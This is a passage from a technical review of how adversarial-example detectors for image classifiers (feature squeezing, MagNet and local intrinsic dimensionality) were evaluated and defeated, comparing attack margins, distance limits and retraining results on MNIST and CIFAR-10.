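Sharma and Chen report distances even where no example got past the detector, so the "successful" examples they averaged over must be those that fooled the classifier, whether or not the detector caught them.

At κ = 10, both targeted versions of Carlini–Wagner fail completely, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that their detector caught every example from the $L_2$ version. But the untargeted version, which has an easier goal, gets 32% of CIFAR-10 images through at the same κ. Xu and colleagues had run Carlini–Wagner only with targets, so they would have found part of the weakness on CIFAR-10 by running the untargeted version, without making the attack stronger.

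On MNIST at κ = 30, the Carlini–Wagner attack does best on the least likely class, which should be the hardest target, and worst when any wrong class counts as success. The size of the changes probably explains this. Reaching the least likely class took an average $L_2$ change of 4.81, compared with 3.02 for the untargeted attack, and larger changes are more likely to survive squeezing. On CIFAR-10, where the thresholds and filters differ, the least likely class is the hardest target at low κ, as expected.

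These attacks even did better than the one written for the detector. When the defenders ran He and colleagues' adaptive attack on MNIST with no limit on the changes, it succeeded less often than EAD at κ = 20 and needed slightly larger changes:

| Goal on MNIST | Adaptive attack | Average $L_2$ | EAD, κ = 20 | Average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 2.80 | 80% | 2.77 |
| Next class | 44% | 4.14 | 65% | 3.75 |
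| Least likely class | 24% | 4.67 | 78% | 4.12 |

The small differences mean little, because the two groups used different images and Sharma and Chen's averages include images that the detector caught. The 54-point gap for the least likely class is too large to explain that way. The adaptive attack was designed with knowledge of the defence but made poor use of it, relying on chance to get past the rounding step. EAD did not account for the rounding, but its images were misclassified by a large enough margin that rounding did not undo the error.

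### How a larger margin gets past the detector

A classifier with two classes is enough to show the mechanism. Let the wrong class lead by $m$ logits on the altered image and by $m'$ on the squeezed copy. The softmax turns a lead of $m$ into a probability $\sigma(m)$, and the detector's score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, because whatever one class loses the other gains:

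$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad s = 2\,\big|\sigma(m) - \sigma(m')\big|$$

Suppose squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead over the right class by 15 logits. An attack at κ = 10 gives the wrong class a lead of 10, which squeezing reduces to −5, so the right class is ahead again. The probability of the wrong class drops from 99.995% to 0.67%, the score is 1.99 out of a possible 2, and the detector rejects the image. An attack at κ = 30 gives the wrong class a lead of 30, which squeezing reduces to 15. The probability of the wrong class stays above 99.9999%, the score is less than a millionth, and the detector accepts the image.

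Squeezing did exactly the same damage in both cases. Softmax probabilities barely change once one class is far ahead, so a detector that compares them misses a drop in that lead from 30 logits to 15.

The same formula gives the lead that must remain after squeezing. With κ at 10 or more, $\sigma(m)$ is practically 1, and the score simplifies to $2/(1+e^{m'})$. For a threshold $\tau$, the detector accepts the image if

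$$m' \geq \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The MNIST threshold of 0.0029 gives $\ln(688.7)$, or about 6.5 logits, so the model must still give the wrong class at least 99.86% probability on the squeezed copy. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 gives $\ln(0.754)$, or about −0.3. Because this value is negative, the model may label the squeezed copy correctly, as long as it still gives the wrong class at least 43% probability. The defenders' ImageNet threshold of 1.2128 gives about −0.4, so that detector should be vulnerable to the same approach, though Sharma and Chen did not attack it.

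With ten classes, the formula still holds if $m'$ compares the wrong class with the other nine combined. The wrong class's lead over the runner-up may then have to be up to 2.2 logits larger.

On MNIST, then, an adversarial example made at κ = 10 passes only if it loses less than about 3.5 logits to squeezing, while one made at κ = 40 can lose more than 33. The success rates give a rough estimate of the actual loss. By interpolation, half of the untargeted MNIST examples pass at a κ of about 27 for Carlini–Wagner and 15 for EAD. Subtracting 6.5 suggests that a Carlini–Wagner example typically loses about 21 logits to squeezing and an EAD example about 8.

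Success rates rose with κ, which shows that squeezing did not cancel all of the added margin here. This result was not guaranteed. A higher margin requires a larger change to the image, and squeezing could have undone the extra change too, removing as much margin as the higher κ added.

### Why EAD needs a smaller margin

EAD's $L_1$ penalty concentrates the change in fewer pixels, and we can estimate how many from the averages in the MNIST table. If an attack changes $k$ pixels by the same amount $a$, then $L_1 = ka$ and $L_2 = a\sqrt{k}$, so $k = (L_1/L_2)^2$ and $a = L_2^2/L_1$. Real changes are uneven, but this is a reasonable approximation. At κ = 10, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner change is equivalent to altering about 115 pixels by 0.18 each, and the EAD change is equivalent to altering about 25 pixels by 0.46 each.

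The one-bit filter turns a black pixel that has risen to 0.18 back to black. A pixel at 0.46 is close to the cutoff of 0.5, and EAD's largest changes average 0.88, well beyond it. Once a pixel crosses the cutoff, the filter turns it fully white, which enlarges the attacker's change. The median filter can still erase an isolated white pixel, but not one with enough altered neighbours. As κ rises, the Carlini–Wagner changes also grow past the cutoff (the largest change averages 0.83 at κ = 40), and EAD's advantage shrinks.

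The five-bit filter on CIFAR-10 has steps about eight brightness levels wide. At κ = 10 the equivalent change is about two levels for Carlini–Wagner and six for EAD, so EAD's changes survive rounding more often. At κ = 50 even the Carlini–Wagner change is about nine levels, more than a full step. EAD's lead is smaller on CIFAR-10 from the start, perhaps because most of the detection there comes from the median filter, which is good at removing sparse changes. The median filter alone caught 83.6% of the defenders' adversarial examples, compared with 84.5% for all three squeezers together.

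Sharma and Chen's CIFAR-10 results contradict their claim that EAD beats Carlini–Wagner in all cases. The two attacks tie for two of the three goals at κ = 30, and Carlini–Wagner is ahead by two to four points for every goal at κ = 50. With 100 images per test, gaps that small could be due to chance. The evidence supports the narrower claim that EAD helps at low margins and mainly on MNIST.

Raising κ also helps adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) tested a defended network with examples made from 1,000 MNIST digits on three undefended ones. At κ = 10, the untargeted EAD examples fooled the defended network 39.9% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner examples 4.9%. At κ = 50, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. Getting past the squeezing detector resembles a transfer attack,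 because a classifier that receives squeezed images behaves somewhat like a second network and the example has to work on both.

EAD probably also weakens the defenders' idea of drawing the one-bit cutoff at random. Random cutoffs worked against an attack tuned to a cutoff of exactly 0.5, but a black pixel that EAD has turned almost white is above any cutoff the defenders were likely to draw. Neither group tested EAD against random cutoffs.

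### The dispute over the 0.3 limit on MNIST

Xu and colleagues clipped the adaptive attack to a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel. The MNIST successes all come from settings that exceed this limit. The smallest average $L_\infty$ change at any successful setting in the table is 0.67.

An attack must change pixels by a large amount to get past the one-bit filter, because few MNIST pixels start close enough to the filter's cutoff to cross it with a smaller change. Testing the filter on MNIST under a limit of 0.3 therefore largely determines the result in advance.

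*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) makes this point about classifiers without a detector. An ordinary network whose inputs were rounded to black and white had about the same $L_\infty$ robustness as the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. The paper attributes this to MNIST images being nearly binary and warns that MNIST results do not always carry over to harder tasks. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees before running I-FGSM was enough to evade the rounding network.

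A different distance can reverse the verdict. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran a large set of attacks on a network with a one-bit filter and on a plain one:

| Limit on the attack | Accuracy with one-bit filter | Accuracy of plain network |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty \leq 0.3$ | 64% | 0% |
| $L_2 \leq 1.5$ | 3% | 8% |

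The filter looks excellent by the first measure but useless by the second. Even the exact value of the $L_\infty$ limit matters. At a limit of 0.3, Madry and colleagues' network looked better than one of Schott and colleagues' networks, but Schott and colleagues report that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured theirs.

The defenders' clipping result, in which the adaptive attack succeeded on only 1% of images at 0.3, probably underestimates what an attacker could do within that limit. The attacks behind the 64% searched within 0.3 from the start and fooled a filtered network on about a third of images, presumably by using the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. Beating the detector is harder, since the network must also misclassify the unfiltered image and the median-filtered copy.

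One argument for the limit is that a defence should be tested on its own terms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attackers should keep to the defenders' stated threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and limits. An attack outside it may be important research, but they do not count it as a break. One example they give is Sharma and Chen's 2017 attack, which ignored the 0.3 limit in Madry and colleagues' public challenge. Yet they also list the 2018 paper attacking feature squeezing among those that exposed incorrect or incomplete tests.

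Those two judgements are compatible because the defences' makers had made different commitments. Madry and colleagues set the limit of 0.3 on changes to any pixel before anyone attacked their defence. Xu and colleagues introduced it when they responded to the adaptive attack, and their main test did not apply it. In six of the ten attacks in that test on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged at least 0.66. The detector's 98.2% detection rate includes its successes against those attacks. If changes above 0.3 are ruled out, those successes must be excluded too.

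In their 2017 paper, Sharma and Chen also argue that $L_\infty$ is a poor guide to what people notice. They found that PGD at ε = 0.3 spreads plainly visible grey noise over the whole digit. EAD darkens or brightens a few pixels almost completely, and they judged the result much closer to the original. The defenders' own measurements give this some support. The average $L_2$ distance was 4.76 for their BIM examples, which stayed within an $L_\infty$ distance of about 0.3, and 5.91 for their FGSM examples. It was 3.80 for untargeted EAD at κ = 40, which got 97% of images past the detector.

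Sharma and Chen also retrained Madry and colleagues' network with larger limits. At 0.3, it classified 91% of attacked images correctly. At 0.4, training collapsed, and accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unmodified digits, roughly what a network scores by always answering "1". They attribute this to the visible distortion at such limits. The collapse also means that 0.3 was the largest limit they tried at which the defence could be trained, which is a poor reason to treat it as the largest change people would overlook.

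Small $L_\infty$ changes can even change which digit an image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of MNIST images that people label differently but that become identical after one-bit rounding, so a classifier behind the filter has to give both the same label. It withstands changes of up to about 0.5 partly because the rounding removes some changes that matter to a human reader.

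Sharma and Chen's MNIST experiment is not evidence against the detector if changes must stay within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. If the limit is instead the $L_2$ distance of the defenders' own BIM images, the experiment shows that the detector fails almost completely against untargeted attacks. For next-class attacks, EAD at κ = 30 succeeds 97% of the time at an average $L_2$ distance of 4.45, which is also below the BIM figure. The $L_2$ limit seems fairer for this filter because the $L_\infty$ limit rules out in advance the only kind of change that can work, though it does not settle whether a person would be fooled.

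Better attacks might also beat the detector with smaller changes. Schott and colleagues exploited the one-bit filter by setting each altered pixel either to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which is enough for the filter to turn it white. EAD doesn't take this cutoff into account and changes some pixels by nearly the full range. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that a newer attack needed a median $L_2$ change of 1.15 on Madry and colleagues' network, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. So the distances in Sharma and Chen's tables were sufficient to beat the detector, but the smallest sufficient change could be well below them.

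### CIFAR-10 under a tighter limit

The dispute over 0.3 hardly arises for colour photographs, because changing every pixel by that much is far more than a slight change. Budgets today are much smaller. *RobustBlack* (2024), for instance, tests defended classifiers at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Sharma and Chen's best-known result on CIFAR-10, a 100% success rate with untargeted I-FGSM, used an average $L_\infty$ change of 0.070, or about 18/255. That is more than twice the common budget of 8/255 (0.031) and slightly above 16/255.

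Their paper gives no I-FGSM success rate at 8/255, but in the defenders' test, FGSM beat the whole system on roughly 67% of images with changes of only about 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can do at least that well by using half of it. Feature squeezing is therefore still weak against untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under today's usual limit of 8/255, although these results don't show that such attacks succeed 100% of the time.

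The true figure at 8/255 may be a good deal higher than 67%. I-FGSM changed most pixels by less than the 18 levels it was allowed. Its average $L_2$ distance was 1.83, equivalent to changing every colour value by about eight levels. A search limited to eight levels might still succeed less often, since the pixels that changed most may have mattered most. But the attack took only ten steps, with no restarts, so a better search was possible.

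In targeted attacks, I-FGSM reached 100% success for both targets, but at an average change of 0.30, about 76/255. Carlini–Wagner at κ = 50 did nearly as well at 0.17 to 0.18, still more than five times 8/255. Sharma and Chen therefore give no evidence that an attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives while staying within the 8/255 limit.

Such changes are easier to see in some photographs than in others. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that high-contrast images keep their apparent class even under large perturbations, while low-contrast images can lose it under smaller ones. A single limit for the whole dataset will therefore be too strict for some pictures and too loose for others. The paper treats 32/255 as a very large perturbation. The untargeted attack's change of 18/255 is below that, and the targeted attack's 76/255 is more than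 twice as large.

### How far to raise the strength

From these results, Sharma and Chen recommend that defences in general be tested at the "maximal adversary strength where examples remain visually similar to the inputs". This corrects the error in the original test, which used one mild setting to represent a whole range. It also rules out attacks that change the image so much that a wrong answer is not the classifier's fault. But the limit depends on a judgement of similarity, for which Sharma and Chen offer little evidence.

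Sharma and Chen judged similarity by looking at pictures, without a study of human viewers. The printed EAD examples were selected at random, which is better than hand-picking them, but they stop at κ = 30 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, below the settings with the highest success rates (40 and 70). A reader who accepts the pictures as similar can therefore credit EAD with untargeted success rates of 95% on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the best in the tables. Sharma and Chen concede that the distortion is more apparent when the attack targets the least likely class, but they still consider those images acceptable.

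Sharma and Chen acknowledge that I-FGSM fails their own test on MNIST, where the digits are clearly distorted at the settings that succeed. This happens because an attacker with a budget (ε) of 0.5 can turn every pixel of any image the same middle grey, and the untargeted attack used about 0.9. Sharma and Chen also describe I-FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 as having minimal visual distortion at high ε, in a figure that runs up to 0.5. That is believable near 0.07, where the untargeted attack already succeeded every time, but it cannot be true in general of a budget large enough to erase the picture.

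The MNIST results for targeted I-FGSM also show that a larger budget does not make an attack stronger if the search cannot use it. With a budget near 1, an attacker could replace the digit with a genuine picture of the target class and succeed every time. I-FGSM succeeded only 78% and 67% of the time, and the failures must come from the attack, which took ten large steps and never restarted. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that success rises with the budget and eventually reaches 100%, because if it does not, something is wrong with the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a classifier of ballot images got every attacked image wrong at a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% of them right at 255/255.

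In other cases, a larger budget reveals nothing new. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) raised ε from 2/255 to 32/255 on medical images, and white-box success against convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. A tester who reported only the result at 32/255 would have missed that the attacks succeed about as often at 2/255. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve of success against budget, which also lets readers apply whatever limit they consider fair.

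They also go further than Sharma and Chen. They regard a test with non-adaptive attacks as of very limited use when the defence survives, however strong the attack settings. A defence must therefore at least survive these attacks at their strongest settings, which feature squeezing failed to do on CIFAR-10. A defence that survives them still needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

For attacks such as EAD, which have no fixed budget, the natural curve would use the smallest κ that works for each image, because an attacker has no reason to apply κ = 40 to a digit that gets past the defence at κ = 20. EAD got 80% of MNIST digits past the defence at κ = 20 with an average $L_2$ change of 2.77, so an attacker would need the larger changes made at higher settings only for the other 20%.

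## MagNet and local intrinsic dimensionality: detectors tested at too few settings

The MagNet paper, from the same year as feature squeezing, tested its defence more thoroughly in one respect, by running the Carlini–Wagner attack at margins from κ = 0 to κ = 100. The defence held up throughout, but all these attacks measured changes by $L_2$ distance, and a later group got past MagNet by adding an $L_1$ penalty. Another detector, based on a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), performed excellently at κ = 0 but almost stopped working at higher margins.

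### How MagNet works

Meng and Chen (2017) base *MagNet* on the idea that the images belonging to a task, such as all plausible handwritten digits, lie on a thin surface (a manifold) within the space of possible images. Adversarial examples lie off that surface, some far away and some very close to it.

MagNet trains autoencoders on ordinary images only. An autoencoder reproduces images on the surface well and other images badly, so a detector can use the reconstruction error

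$$E(x) = \|x - AE(x)\|_p$$

and reject any image whose error exceeds a threshold. An adversarial example close to the surface has a small error and gets through. For these, MagNet has a reformer, which gives the classifier the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the image itself. The reconstruction should lie closer to the surface and so lose the attacker's change.

On CIFAR-10, two more detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. Meng and Chen noticed that this comparison fails once the softmax saturates, so they first divide the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40. In a two-class problem with a temperature of 10, the wrong class's probability drops from 95% to 82% when its lead falls from 30 logits to 15, the change that feature squeezing missed.

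The MagNet paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier but not the defence's parameters, and it concedes that MagNet fails against an attacker who also knows those parameters. For a grey-box attacker, who knows MagNet's design and training data but not its parameters, the paper proposes training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each input.

### Meng and Chen's own tests

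A defence counted as successful if it either rejected the adversarial example or classified it correctly. By that measure, MagNet scored at least 99% against nine of ten attacks on MNIST and 92% against the tenth. On CIFAR-10, its scores ranged from 76.3% to 100%.

Some of these attacks were very weak. On MNIST, FGSM had a budget of 0.005 or 0.01, at most a thirtieth of the usual 0.3, and the undefended classifier still classified 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attacks were a better test, since they reduced that classifier's accuracy to 0%.

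In the sweep over κ, the reformer removes most of the small changes at low κ, and the detectors catch most of the large ones at high κ. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's score dips in between, where the changes are too large to remove reliably but too small to detect. Meng and Chen called this a window of opportunity for the attacker, and it matters for later attacks, though MagNet still scored above 80% there.

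Xu and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors, without the reformer, on their own adversarial examples. The detectors caught 91.77% of them on MNIST but only 50.36% on CIFAR-10, with low false positive rates of 0.40% and 1.28%.

The grey-box test was much weaker than the κ sweep. Meng and Chen removed the detectors, because the Carlini–Wagner attack could not handle them, and ran the attack at κ = 0 against one of eight autoencoders. Accuracy fell to about 0% if MagNet used the same autoencoder and stayed above 90% if it used a different one. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, as expected from a one-in-eight chance of a match. This result is weak evidence of how MagNet would perform against an attacker who targets many autoencoders at once or sets κ above 0.

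Meng and Chen did acknowledge that their good results might have come from attacks that were "not powerful enough".

### Substitute autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out the grey-box attack that Meng and Chen had left out. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single image that would defeat all of them, in the hope that it would also defeat the defender's. In outline, their attack minimises

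$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is a substitute reformer, $\ell$ is the usual Carlini–Wagner loss on the reformed image, $D_j$ is a substitute detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. To leave some margin on both the loss and the detector scores, they set κ = 1 and chose thresholds that rejected 1% of ordinary images, whereas the real MNIST detectors rejected about 0.1%.

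| Data and model | Targeted success | Average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet therefore forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. If spread evenly over the image, the CIFAR-10 change would still be only about two brightness levels per colour value. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller changes.

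They also beat APE-GAN on every image, this time with full access to the defence. APE-GAN is a purifier that uses a generative network where MagNet uses an autoencoder. It made matters worse, because its reconstructions were about 35% further from the original images than the adversarial examples were.

### An $L_1$ penalty and a medium κ

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, tested MagNet against a weaker attacker, who doesn't know about the defence and so can't train substitutes for it. They used Carlini–Wagner and EAD to make untargeted examples on the undefended classifier, using 1,000 images from each dataset, and then passed the examples to MagNet. They tried κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, in steps of 5.

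The table gives the best success rate for each β, the weight of EAD's $L_1$ penalty, with the κ that produced it. EAD kept the successful candidate with the smallest combined $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalty.

| Attack | MNIST success | Average $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 success | Average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 10% (κ = 15) | 1.48 | 52% (κ = 20) | 0.13 |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 46.2% (κ = 20) | 2.17 | 69.2% (κ = 15) | 0.24 |
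| EAD, β = 0.01 | 87.8% (κ = 15) | 2.51 | 74.5% (κ = 15) | 0.38 |
| EAD, β = 0.05 | 90.1% (κ = 15) | 2.73 | 77.0% (κ = 15) | 0.54 |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | 90.2% (κ = 15) | 2.80 | 78.6% (κ = 15) | 0.68 |

The $L_1$ penalty made a large difference on MNIST and a moderate one on CIFAR-10. EAD's changes are also larger by $L_2$, so the two attacks are not matched exactly for size. But size alone can't explain the gap, because Carlini–Wagner's changes grow with κ, and no κ in the range got it past 10% on MNIST. A plausible explanation is that EAD alters fewer pixels and so adds less to an error that one of the MNIST detectors sums over the whole image. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and their $L_1$ averages for MNIST don't help to check it, because from β = 0.01 upwards EAD's are smaller than its $L_2$ averages, which is impossible for ordinary $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances.

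The absolute rates may not apply to the original MagNet, because Lu and colleagues trained their own version and could not reproduce the original's performance. At the worst κ, their version let through 52% of the Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, while Meng and Chen's let through less than 20%. The original might also have stopped more of the EAD examples.

Every attack in the table did best at κ = 15 or 20, well below the top of the range. Success against feature squeezing had kept rising with κ, but an attacker who turned κ up to the maximum against MagNet would push the examples out of the dip and into the range where the detectors catch them. The attacker would then conclude that the defence was stronger than it is. To find the strongest attack on a defence, a tester has to try the whole range of settings.

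Lu and colleagues then tried to repair MagNet. On MNIST, Meng and Chen had left out the detectors that compare probabilities. Adding them cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, but also lowered accuracy on unmodified digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Increasing the autoencoders' filters from 3 to 256 per layer made MagNet better against Carlini–Wagner, but EAD's best rate rose to 94.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised EAD's best rate from 79.8% to 93.7%.

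Other tests don't support a general rule that $L_1$ attacks are harder to detect. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) ran PGD with the size of the change limited in three distances, and measured MagNet's detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a more suspicious score than a random ordinary image. An AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing. With PGD's ordinary loss, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 49.8% for $L_1$ attacks, 52.3% for $L_2$ and 79.2% for $L_\infty$. On MNIST the averages were 98.2%, 90.6% and 98.5%, so $L_1$ attacks were easier to detect than $L_2$ attacks and almost as easy as $L_\infty$ attacks.

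That seems to contradict the 90% success of EAD on MNIST, but the attacks differ in strength as well as in distance measure. PGD changes the image as much as its budget allows, while EAD at κ = 15 stops much earlier, and Granese and colleagues found that larger changes were generally easier to detect. Their averages also include $L_\infty$ budgets of up to 0.5, enough to turn a whole photograph grey, so the 79.2% on CIFAR-10 probably makes MagNet look better than it is. Testing with one $L_1$ attack and one $L_2$ attack is better than testing with either alone, but the strength of each still has to vary.

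### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an image's neighbours are arranged. If points fill an $m$-dimensional space evenly, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid. One can therefore estimate the dimension around a point from the distances to its neighbours. With $r_i(x)$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

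$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)} + \dots + \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is about 8.5. Similar distances give a higher estimate because most of a ball's volume in a high-dimensional space lies near its edge, so the neighbours are nearly all at the same distance.

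Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. An ordinary image sits on the thin surface that its class occupies. An attacker can change any pixel, and the changes push the image off that surface to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions.

Their detector computes an image's LID at every layer of the network, using the layer's activations as coordinates and a random batch of 100 ordinary images as possible neighbours. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then uses these values to label the image as adversarial or not. Unlike MagNet, the detector needs adversarial examples for training, along with ordinary images and images with random noise.

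They trained and tested a separate detector for each attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 AUC was lower for a one-step gradient attack (82.38%) and for a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes (82.51%). A detector trained only on the one-step attack still reached 93.32% against Carlini–Wagner, which suggested that different attacks have similar detectable effects.

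Ma and colleagues used default attack settings and left variations in confidence to future work. They also said their main aim was to describe adversarial examples, not to offer a pure defence. But they did try an adaptive attack that added the LID to the Carlini–Wagner objective, and it failed against the full detector on every image.

### What greater confidence did to LID

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain why that adaptive attack failed. The gradient of the LID depends on the image's current nearest neighbours, but these change as the image moves, so the gradient keeps pointing the search in the wrong direction. A success rate of zero with no limit on the changes was already a sign that the attack was flawed.

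They then ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples against the plain CIFAR-10 classifier. These cut its accuracy to 2% within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, which is about four brightness levels and about half the usual budget of 8/255. The LID detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), a paper on a rival detector, independently found the same weakness. LID detectors set to a 5% false positive rate caught between 81% and 91% of Carlini–Wagner examples on four datasets when κ was 0, but less than 2% on all four when κ was 50. If the thresholds stayed the same, the detectors flagged the κ = 50 examples less often than they flagged ordinary images.

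A likely reason is that an example at κ = 0 stops at the boundary between classes, where its neighbours come from both classes, while an example at κ = 50 lies deep inside the wrong class. Its neighbours in the network's later layers would mostly be ordinary members of that class, and its LID would look ordinary too. The detector on Biggio and Roli's robot failed in much the same way.

So the AUC of 98.94% measured how well a detector fitted to examples at κ = 0 detects other examples at κ = 0. The detector may have learned to detect closeness to a decision boundary, and an attacker can move examples away from the boundary without knowing that the detector exists.

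### Retraining the detector on stronger examples

A defender can reply that the detector failed at high κ only because it had never seen such examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this by training a new LID detector for each attack at each κ, then testing it on that same attack and κ. They also trained detectors on a mixture of all five margins. The table shows the share of adversarial examples detected:

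| κ | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner: same κ / mixed | CIFAR-10, EAD: same κ / mixed | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner: same κ / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% / 44.6% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 58.6% / 44.8% |
| 10 | 65.4% / 43.1% | 60.4% / 43.1% | 53.8% / 44.8% |
| 20 | 43.2% / 42.7% | 46.9% / 43.3% | 36.8% / 31.1% |
| 30 | 43.3% / 43.7% | 44.3% / 44.6% | 31.5% / 31.9% |
| 40 | 40.4% / 41.7% | 41.3% / 43.1% | 48.9% / 39.2% |

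Retraining raised the detection rate from 2% to about 40%. But on CIFAR-10, even a detector trained on the exact attack and margin caught fewer than half of the examples at κ = 20 and above. The $L_1$ penalty made a difference only at the lowest setting, where the detector caught 89.2% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 42.9% of EAD examples. When EAD instead kept the successful example with the smallest $L_1$ distance, the detector caught 64.7%, so the selection rule alone changed the result by more than 20 points.

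Lu and colleagues conclude that training on mixed margins ruins the detector. On CIFAR-10, however, mixing made the detector as poor at κ = 0 as it already was at κ = 40, and detection at the higher margins hardly worsened. Low- and high-confidence examples may differ from ordinary images in opposite directions, and a logistic regression with one number per layer cannot easily fit both. More detailed features might help. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes the multiLID method, which keeps each neighbour's term separate instead of adding them up, giving 80 numbers where the original gives 8.

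The detection rates also make the detector look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues report no false positive rate, and the AUC for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 was still about 83% at κ = 20 and above. A defender could catch more of these examples by lowering the cutoff and accepting more false alarms.

In their other experiment, they made the adversarial examples on a different network and transferred them to the protected one, again with detectors trained on the same attack and κ. At κ = 40 on MNIST, the LID detector caught 36.3% of the Carlini–Wagner examples and 31.3% of the EAD examples. Subtracting the few that the classifier still labelled correctly leaves success rates of about 61% and 68%. The detector caught even fewer on CIFAR-10, but mostly because few transferred examples fooled the classifier. At κ = 0, the classifier labelled 96.3% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples correctly,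 and the detector flagged only 1%. At κ = 40, only about 10% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 19% of EAD examples got past both the detector and the classifier. Transfer is therefore a much weaker threat to the LID detector on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Studies of other trained detectors have reached different conclusions about which examples to train on. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) found that a detector trained at a large ε did poorly at a small ε, while one trained at a small ε did reasonably well at a large ε. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) found that, within one attack, detectors typically generalized only to stronger versions. But *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) reports that a detector trained on strong attacks did well on weak ones. LID detectors trained at κ = 0 failed at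 κ = 50, which contradicts the advice to train on mild examples. A larger ε may enlarge the same trace, whereas a larger κ can move the example to a region where the trace disappears.

The choice of attack matters as well as its strength. Granese and colleagues trained LID detectors on PGD at a single $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255 and tested them on many attacks. They grouped the attacks by distance and budget, and counted an image as detected only if the detector caught every successful attack on it within a group. The average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 64.0%. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a detector that averaged over 98% on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10 when trained on DeepFool, but it scored below 50% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when trained on EAD.

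Test designs have improved only partly. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested both MagNet and LID, added a high-confidence attack modelled on the one that broke LID. But it ran the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0, and it still trained and tested LID on one attack at a time.

All of this retraining uses examples made without targeting the detector. *GAT* (2019) instead trains detectors on examples made to fool them, and reports that they withstand attacks significantly stronger than the one used in training. In its main comparison, the stronger attacks used different numbers and sizes of steps within the same 8/255 budget, and the detectors' scores hardly changed.

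## Detectors that greater confidence alone does not defeat

Raising κ got adversarial examples past feature squeezing and LID, but some detectors catch high-confidence errors as easily as low-confidence ones. An attacker has to change the attack's objective to evade these detectors, and a poorly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

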